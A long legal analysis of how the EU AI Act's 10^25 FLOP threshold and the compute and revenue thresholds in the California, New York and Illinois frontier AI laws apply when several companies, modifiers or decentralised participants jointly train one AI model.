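The EU AI Act counts computation by model, not by company. Article 51(2) covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that such a model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption classifies it as a model "with systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, in addition to meeting the documentation and copyright duties that come with any general-purpose model.

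"Cumulative" means that operations are added up over the training of one model. Neither that word nor "used", which has no subject here, specifies which actors' operations to add. The natural reading is that every operation counts, whoever performed it, so the three companies' model exceeds the threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Two questions remain: which company is the provider, since the duties fall on the provider alone, and whether further training by somebody else belongs to the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

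### From pre-training to notification

Developers often build one model from another, for example by merging the weights (the parameters) of several models or by distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. Because this can make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, the European Commission understands "model" broadly. A model starts with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. All later development by the provider, "or on behalf of the provider", is part of the same model, even after release. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it, the company has one model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it gives the new version a different name.

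A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training computation before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the two weeks begin with that estimate. If it is lower, the provider must monitor the total throughout the model's life.

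The estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider uses its best judgement. The three companies could therefore estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith and not notify, without breaking the rules, even though their true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is a fifth over the threshold.

### Who is the provider of a joint model?

The guidelines deal with joint projects in a single example. If a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the European Commission considers that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium might be the provider instead. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment but doesn't list criteria for choosing between the two.

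If one of the three companies coordinates the project, it will therefore usually be the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission and carry the duties for the whole model, including the 8 × 10²⁴ operations that its partners performed. The partners don't become providers merely by contributing.

Whether the coordinator or the consortium is the provider can affect the maximum fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit. A coordinator with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If the provider is a new consortium with no turnover, and the Commission looks only at the consortium's own accounts, the limit is €15 million.

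The example also assumes that the consortium releases the model. If each company instead sold a copy under its own brand, all three could fit the Act's definition of a provider, which is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. But "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, so the first company to release it could be the only provider. The example is even harder to apply to decentralised projects, which may have no coordinator.

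A coordinator also needs its partners' computation figures to estimate the total. The guidelines include a substitute test for modifiers who can't find out how much computation went into the original model, but nothing similar for coordinators. Coordinators would therefore be wise to secure the figures by contract.

### Modifiers and the one-third test

A modifier, for the European Commission, is an actor who changes a model and is "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, it asks whether the training compute for the modification is greater than a third of the original model's. (This rule is in paragraph 63, although the guidelines'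 own cross-references point to paragraph 60.)

The substitute test applies when the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose. For example, a modifier of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider if it knows the original figure, but only about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, an eightieth as much, if it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it.

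The Commission made the test relative because training a model on a given amount of new data takes more operations when the model has more parameters. A fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

An earlier draft had a fixed limit. *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that fine-tuning created a new model if it took more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The limit covered fine-tuning in general, "including a third-party model", so a company could also have created a new model by further training its own. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, shows that the final text applies the compute test only to downstream actors. For the model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the final text is about 800 times higher than in the draft.

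Modifiers who become providers usually have to document only their own changes and the data they used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

It isn't always obvious who has modified a model. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface, without receiving the weights, may therefore not count as a modifier.

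### What enters the total

The European Commission generally wants providers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The rule has no exception for operations that a partner performed, but it does exempt certain kinds of work, and these exemptions can matter a great deal when partners divide a project.

| What a partner does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
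| Trains the model itself | Yes |
| Trains a second model, whose weights the partners merge with the first | Yes |
| Generates training data that stays private | Yes, including any data the partners discard |
| Generates training data and publishes it | No |
| Trains a "teacher" model for distillation | No |
| Trains a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training | No |
| Tests the finished model for dangerous abilities | No |

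Suppose two companies each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they merge the weights, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. If they instead use the second model as a teacher for the first, the computation used to train the second model does not count, but the computation it uses to generate private training data does. If generating the data takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, even though the companies have used more computation than in the merger.

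The Commission says published data doesn't count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. It gives no reason for leaving out the training of teacher models. One reason might be that the developer of the new model often doesn't know how much computation went into somebody else's teacher. That reason is weak when the two companies are partners, because the teacher's developer can tell the other company.

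The Commission evidently counts training after release, since it tells providers to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. But Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the cumulative amount of computation as including work to improve the model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that later training doesn't count. That argument would be weak for a substantially improved version, because the extra training took place before that version was deployed.

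### The same training, divided differently

One firm uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train a model, and further training uses another 3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. In this simplified example, all these operations directly update the model's parameters, so there is no dispute about which to include.

If the same firm does both parts, it has one model above the threshold and must notify the Commission. This is also true if it hires a contractor for the second part, because the contractor works on the firm's behalf. The firm is still the provider, and the contractor has no duties of its own under these rules.

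If an independent modifier does the second part, the one-third test applies. The modifier has used 3 × 10²⁴, more than a third of the original 8 × 10²⁴ (37.5%), so it becomes the provider of the modified model. The original firm's model stays at 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

It is less clear whether the modified model has systemic risk. The special presumption for modified models applies only if the original already had systemic risk, which this one didn't. But the European Commission says that when a developer builds a model on existing weights, the computation used to produce those weights counts. On that basis, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the modifier has to notify the Commission. The guidelines don't include an example like this, so this answer depends on combining two passages that the Commission didn't explicitly connect.

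A slightly smaller second part gives a different result:

| Who does the second part | 3 × 10²⁴ more (total 1.1 × 10²⁵) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ more (total 1.05 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| The same firm | The firm must notify | The firm must notify |
| A contractor | The firm must notify | The firm must notify |
| An independent modifier | The modifier becomes a provider and must notify | The modifier stays below a third, so nobody has to notify |

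In the last case, the modifier used 31.25% of the original amount. The model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but under the indicative criterion nobody has systemic-risk duties for it.

This gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. If the original model took X operations and the modifier adds at most X/3, the total is at most 4X/3, which exceeds 10²⁵ only if X is above 7.5 × 10²⁴. Because X is at most 10²⁵ in this range, a single modifier can bring the total to at most about 1.33 × 10²⁵.

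Several modifiers in a row can raise the total further. If three of them each add 2.5 × 10²⁴ to the same model, the total rises from 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.55 × 10²⁵, though none of them has used more than a third of the original amount. The guidelines contain no instruction to add these modifications together. The Irish forestry rules had the same weakness. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that one of the modifications changed the model significantly and treat whoever made it as a provider.

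How the computation is counted therefore depends heavily on whether the second firm is really independent. Suppose two firms agree in advance that one will pre-train a model and the other will finish it. All the computation counts towards one model if they are a client and a contractor or two members of a consortium, but the one-third test applies if they are a provider and a modifier. The guidelines don't define "on behalf of", so firms have some room to choose a convenient label. A test based on whether the parts serve a single function, like the one in EU procurement law, would leave less room, since both firms are working towards one model.

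### Rebuttal and designation

The 10²⁵ figure creates only a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut. When notifying the European Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. The usual argument would be that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

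This standard moves as the most advanced models improve. If the leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as David Sacks estimated, the three companies' model has used little more than a hundredth of that. The companies would have a plausible case, especially if the model did poorly on benchmarks. The Commission considers how far the total exceeds the threshold and what else is known about the model's abilities, and the provider has to supply the evidence. The provider can't rely on its safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

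The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, which could happen if one partner in a consortium does a large amount of further training.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

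Designation could cover a model that stayed below 10²⁵ because its developers used a partner's model as a teacher. It could also cover a modified model that falls into the one-third gap, though the Commission would first have to decide who its provider is. But designation is slow for split projects, because the Commission has to find out about each model and assess it individually.

### What changed in 2026

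The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, and Orrick gave the same date for their release. It is also the only publication date on the download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The conflict between the law firms' dates has raised the question of whether the Commission reissued the guidelines, but both of Mayer Brown's dates appear to be mistakes.

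Mayer Brown's first date has the same day and month, so it is probably off by a year. The second may refer to a separate Q&A from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes that document, which appears to date from the months before enforcement began in August 2026.

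The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that has applied since 27 July 2026, changed the Act itself but not the compute threshold. The AI Act Service Desk marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and there are none in Article 51. As Mayer Brown explains, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. It also banned systems for creating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

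The Commission can change the threshold without an Omnibus. Article 51 requires it to amend the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

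In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave less priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ at the end of July. The AI Board, which represents the member states, met on 18 November, but the summary of that meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no decision on the threshold, so the review appears to be unfinished.

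Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would take the three companies' model out of the systemic-risk class, unless the Commission designated it. The higher threshold wouldn't change how the Act treats cooperation. The gap for independent modifiers would move up to cover original models between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

### Objections and the Commission's answers

Erben and colleagues warned that "cumulative compute" needed clarification. Companies update their models so often that new models are hard to distinguish from modified ones, and training increasingly uses data generated by other models. They recommended counting all computation that directly updates a model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. The European Commission took a similar approach by defining a model's life broadly and then listing exceptions. This works well for a single provider but is less helpful when several companies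 cooperate, because the same training can count or not depending on whether a partner's model is merged with the new one or serves as its teacher.

A related objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. An independent company could considerably improve the abilities of someone else's model with reasoning training like o1's and still stay far below the one-third threshold. The collection containing the study by Erben and colleagues also includes a proposal to recognise new models by changes in their behaviour. This would address the problem more directly but would require testing.

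The European Commission defends the high limit mainly by pointing to the burden on developers. Its *General FAQ* explains that the limit lets the vast majority of them build on existing models without becoming providers. The guidelines add that few modifications currently exceed the one-third limit, that the number may grow, and that the approach may change. This is a reasonable answer to a small firm worried about paperwork, but it doesn't address the concern that a modest amount of training can create a much more capable model. To address that concern, the Commission would have to rely on its broader test of whether the model has changed significantly.

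According to CADE, companies have complained that the distinctions between models, modifications and levels of risk are hard to apply. The AI Office has so far responded mostly by discussing individual cases with them, and it expects to use its formal powers when these discussions aren't enough. Case-by-case discussion may help a consortium that wants to know in advance who its provider is. It helps outsiders less, because they can't see what the AI Office has told other companies.

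Others think the EU trusts providers too much. In an open letter described by Uuk in November 2026, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including those about compute. The Commission can already request information from providers and evaluate their models. For a joint project, it would also need to check the partners' records, since a coordinator could report a total below the threshold by leaving out one partner's operations.

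## Whose computation and revenue count under US frontier AI laws?

California and New York also count operations by model, but their threshold is 10²⁶, not the EU's 10²⁵. Their laws impose duties only on a developer that has used that much computing power on the model, and the heaviest duties apply only if the developer's corporate group has a large revenue. Several companies can therefore jointly train a model above the threshold without any of them clearly having duties.

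The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act its present wording. The version in the state's online code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws define most of the important terms in almost the same words.

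### Two counting units and three comparisons

A frontier model is a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, but only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the same threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

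If a(i) is again the number of operations that company i used, and each company is a separate person, the three definitions work like this:

| Status | Condition | What one adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | a(1) + a(2) + … > 10²⁶ | All operations used to train one model |
| Frontier developer | a(i) > 10²⁶, and company i trained the model or initiated its training | One company's operations on one model |
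| Large frontier developer | The same, and the revenue of company i and its affiliates exceeds $500 million | One corporate group's revenue over a year |

Each law therefore mainly counts operations per model and revenue per corporate group. In the middle row, the same compute threshold applies to a developer instead of a model.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also write and follow a safety framework and summarize for the state its assessments of risks from internal use. The main penalties apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer can't be fined under these provisions, although in California a whistleblower can still sue it for retaliation.

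### What enters the 10²⁶ total

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, neither law lists exceptions. If one partner generates training data or trains a teacher model for another, the text doesn't make clear whether those operations count.

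A model's total computation includes its earlier training. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and an independent firm further trains it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model. If one firm had done all the training, it would be a frontier developer. But on the most natural reading, neither firm is one here, because neither used enough computation on its own.

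A regulator could reply that a developer's computing power must meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and that these include the original training run, so the second firm's total would include the first firm's operations. This reading fits poorly with the words "the person has used". It would also mean that anyone who fine-tuned a freely available model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, even using a ten-thousandth of that amount, could become a frontier developer. The requirement that the developer itself has used the computing power probably exists to protect such small modifiers. The EU's one-third test has a similar purpose, but a modifier in California or New York seems to have no duties until it has itself used more than 10²⁶ operations.

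"Initiated the training" covers a developer whose training run is still under way. Together with "intends to use", it means the duties can begin before the model passes the threshold. "Initiated the training" may also cover a company that commissions a model from a contractor, but neither law explains the phrase.

### Whose use is it?

The model in the opening case, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. If each of the three companies used ten times as much compute, each would use 4 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The result would be a frontier model, but it would have a frontier developer only if a single person or company used more than 10²⁶ operations.

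SB 53 doesn't define "person". If each company is a separate person and used only its own share of the computing power, nobody has any duties for this model. Several passages support that reading. The California Legislature applied the revenue threshold to a developer and its affiliates "collectively", but didn't use that word for the computing power threshold. It also told the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier developer so that it covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier". In the law's findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies and acknowledges that their models may one day require additional legislation.

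The best argument for the opposite result is that "used" doesn't mean "owned" or "operated". A developer who trains a model in a rented data centre has used computing power that belongs to somebody else. Likewise, a company that organises a joint training run and decides what every cluster does arguably uses all of its partners' computing power. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and it would achieve little if three companies could avoid it by each training a third of a dangerous model. This argument is fairly strong against an organiser, who may also have "initiated" the training, but weak against a partner that only carried out its share. If the three companies ran the project as equals, the argument may not apply to any of them.

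The affiliate clause counts affiliates' revenue together but not their computation, so two subsidiaries of one parent could each use 6 × 10²⁵ operations and claim to be below the threshold. However, the parent would have trouble denying that it initiated the training and used both subsidiaries' computing power.

New York's law avoids most of this difficulty by defining "person" to include a partnership, a joint venture, a syndicate or any other "group of persons acting in concert". The three companies have agreed to train one model, so together they are very likely one person who has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Their agreement is the reason for adding their contributions, as in the securities rule on shareholders who act together.

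The definition doesn't determine which member of the group must publish the report or whether each member is responsible if nobody does. The act allows a large developer to argue that another person may be responsible for a harm, but that doesn't determine who has to file the documents. The act also doesn't specify how closely people must cooperate to be "acting in concert". A company that only sells chips to the project presumably isn't, but one that supplies chips, engineers and data in return for a share of the profits might be.

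New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It therefore covers a jointly trained model if even one partner does its share of the training there.

### A joint venture of two firms

Firm A had $2 billion in revenue last year and Firm B had $100 million. Neither controls the other. Together they train a model using 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, either under a contract or through a new company that had no revenue last year.

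The laws define an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another, directly or indirectly. They don't define "control" or give a percentage, unlike the sanctions rule, which uses a 50% test. Revenue includes income from outside AI, so a supermarket chain that trains a frontier model has to count its grocery sales.

| Arrangement | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
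| Contract, each firm uses 8 × 10²⁵ | Probably no frontier developer | A and B together are a frontier developer, but it is unclear whether a large one |
| Contract, A uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ and B uses 4 × 10²⁵ | A is a large frontier developer, and B probably has no duties | A is a large frontier developer, and A and B together may be one too |
| New company does all the training, and A controls it | The new company is a large frontier developer | The same |
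| New company does all the training, and B controls it | The new company is a frontier developer, but not a large one | The same, unless A also acts in concert with it |
| New company does all the training, and A and B own half each | Large only if A counts as controlling it | The same, unless A also acts in concert with it |

In the first row, New York's broad definition of a person allows A and B to be treated as a group, but it leaves unclear how to count the group's revenue. If a group's revenue is the revenue of its members, A and B had $2.1 billion and are a large frontier developer. One could also argue that the group itself earned nothing last year, and that its members' other income counts only if they are its affiliates. The securities rule avoids this ambiguity because it counts all the members' shares in the company.

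In the second row, the firms in California have a reason to choose carefully which of them uses more compute. If they swap their shares, so that B uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and A uses 4 × 10²⁵, then B is the frontier developer, and its revenue is only $100 million. Neither firm then has to write a safety framework, and the state can't impose the main penalty on either, even though the model and the firms' combined wealth are unchanged.

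Neither law defines "control", so it is unclear whether joint control counts, and the answer can determine whether a company is large. Suppose three parents with $200 million in revenue each jointly control a new company that has no revenue. If joint control counts, all three are affiliates of the new company, and their combined $600 million makes it large. None of the parents would be large, because two firms don't become each other's affiliates just by controlling the same subsidiary. If joint control doesn't count, the new company has no affiliates and no revenue, so it isn't large either.

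The partners can share the unfinished model with each other without publishing a transparency report, because neither law counts sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation as "deploying" it. A frontier developer must publish one once it makes the model available to others for use.

New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a statement about its ownership. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more. For publicly traded companies, the threshold is 50%. Regulators would therefore learn who owns a privately held joint venture. The list wouldn't show that two firms had trained a model under a contract, because the firms need not own any part of each other.

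### A university with donated computing power

Suppose a company gives a university free time on its cluster, and the university's researchers train a model on it using 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under California's law, the university is a frontier developer because it trained the model and used the computing power. Who paid is not part of the definition.

The company probably isn't a developer, since it only supplied machines. If supplying machines were enough, every cloud provider would be the developer of its largest customers' models. The company's status is less certain if it asked for the model and receives a copy, because it may then have initiated the training and used its own cluster to do it.

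The company's revenue doesn't count toward the university's $500 million threshold unless one controls the other, and a donation alone doesn't give the company control. The university's own revenue does count, because SB 53 has no exception for universities. The law doesn't define "gross revenues", so a university with enough income from tuition, research grants and hospitals could be a large frontier developer, though a small college with the same model wouldn't be. It is also unclear from the text whether the donation counts as revenue, which would matter to a university with $450 million in other income that received $80 million worth of computing time in the preceding year.

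New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from all duties under its act "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university in another state doesn't get this exemption, even though the act covers its model once somebody deploys it in New York. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a university could lose the exemption for commercial work while keeping it for research. The exemption doesn't extend to companies, so a company that trained a model jointly with a university couldn't rely on it for its own part. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a group formed by the two.

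The act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing partnership in New York. That exemption would have little purpose if a consortium could never be a developer, so it also suggests that legislators expected the law to cover groups.

### From the cost of a model to the revenue of its developer

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the 10²⁶ figure in both laws to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted the number.

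An early version of SB 1047, California's first attempt, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators later added a cost test, and the bill they passed in August 2024 applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His concerns included which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner.

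New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar pair of tests. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a frontier model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. The act also covered some smaller models with similar abilities if their compute costs exceeded $5 million. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million "in the aggregate" on computing to train such models.

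That definition added up a company's spending on all its frontier models but didn't include its partners' spending on those models. If two firms each spent $60 million on a joint model, its $120 million compute cost could make it a frontier model, but neither firm would have spent more than $100 million. If they trained a second model in the same way, each firm's total would rise to $120 million and both could be large developers.

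New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

Later drafters kept 10²⁶ but dropped the cost tests and the reference to expected performance. Dropping the cost tests matters for joint projects because a model's cost includes every partner's spending, while revenue belongs to one corporate group. Three medium-sized firms that pooled their money could easily have met SB 1047's cost test. Under SB 53, their revenues are counted separately unless one controls another.

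### Other states and Congress in late 2026

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. It was the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combined New York's broad definition of a person with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds. But it described a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without the words "the person has used". This wording makes it easier to argue that each partner in a joint project is a developer, and it gives less protection to someone who slightly modifies a very large model.

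Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly kept the cost test as an alternative, so a model qualified if it took more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million. Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that a frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after a letter from the White House.

In Congress, the most relevant proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It also counts operations by model and sets the threshold at 10²⁶, but its tests for developers combine revenue and spending:

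| Status in the federal bill | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Both amounts include affiliates but not independent partners, so two partners that each spent $600 million would stay below the spending test for a large developer despite spending $1.2 billion together. The bill applies to an "entity" without defining the word, so it lacks New York's reference to groups acting in concert. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that controls a company directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.

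Congress could also displace the state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of a clause that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas the bill covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a revised outline under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text wasn't yet available at the end of November. A state rule that adds partners' operations together would probably count as more protective, since it covers more projects.

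*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order doesn't repeal those laws.

Neither California's nor New York's statute has a rule on joint training, so whose computation and revenue count depends on how regulators and courts interpret the general definitions. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the act, and it could use them to explain when companies act in concert and which companies' revenue counts toward a group's total. Nobody can enforce the act before it takes effect in January.

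SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services only a narrow power to recognise federal standards for incident reporting, and only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. California's definitions may therefore remain uncertain until a penalty case reaches a court or the legislature changes them. The Department of Technology could recommend a change in its report due on 1 January. When it reviews the definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All the partners' operations would be simple to add up if they shared their figures before training began, but an outsider would find the total hard to verify.

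## Who answers for a model trained by independent participants on separate hardware?

The three companies in the opening case know who their partners are. In some real projects, dozens of participants have trained one model over the internet, each on its own machines, and may never have met. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training and reserve "distributed" for a single organisation that spreads a training run over several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

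### How participants share the work

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project of this kind, organised by the company Prime Intellect. Thirty independent sponsors helped to train a language model with 10 billion parameters by lending machines in five countries. Each machine held a complete copy of the model and trained it for about 38 minutes on its own share of the text. The machines then spent one to seven minutes averaging their changes, so they all continued from the same new version. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

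Covenant-72B, the largest known pooled run of 2026, took about eight times as much compute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The company Covenant AI organised the run, but anyone with suitable hardware could join without its approval. A program called a validator scored the changes participants submitted and chose at most 20 participants for each update.

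Other projects divide the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model called Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine worked on only one. Machines joined and left throughout the 40 days of training, and most had consumer graphics chips.

| Project | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
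| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 30 sponsors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines |

A project can be open without pooling computing from several contributors. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that the public can follow live. The foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang donated the computing. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Legally, this resembles the university that trains a model on a company's cluster, because one donor supplies the computing and one project uses it.

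None of these models comes near the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and less than a two-hundredth of California's 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that pooled runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 but are unlikely to catch up with the leading models this decade. But the legal thresholds don't rise with the leading models, so a pooled run could cross them much sooner. At that growth rate, one would reach 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. Growth may already have slowed, because Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave three months earlier for the largest runs, and Pluralis-8B was smaller. Still, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing capacity for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

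Participants are harder to count than operations. If a law exempted models trained by fewer than 50 participants, Covenant-72B would qualify if the law counted contributors to any one update (no more than 20), but not if it counted contributors over the whole run (at least 70). The figure of 70 is a minimum because it counts identifiers on a blockchain (a shared public record), and an identifier can pass from one owner to another. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the model had fewer than 100 participants.

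It is also unclear whether participants whose changes were rejected count as contributors. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator used about 17 of the submissions. If the participants did equal amounts of work, counting the rejected submissions would raise the total by more than 40%, to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission counts computation that "contributed" to a model's capabilities, which seems to exclude rejected changes. However, it does count computation used to generate private training data, even if developers later discard the data.

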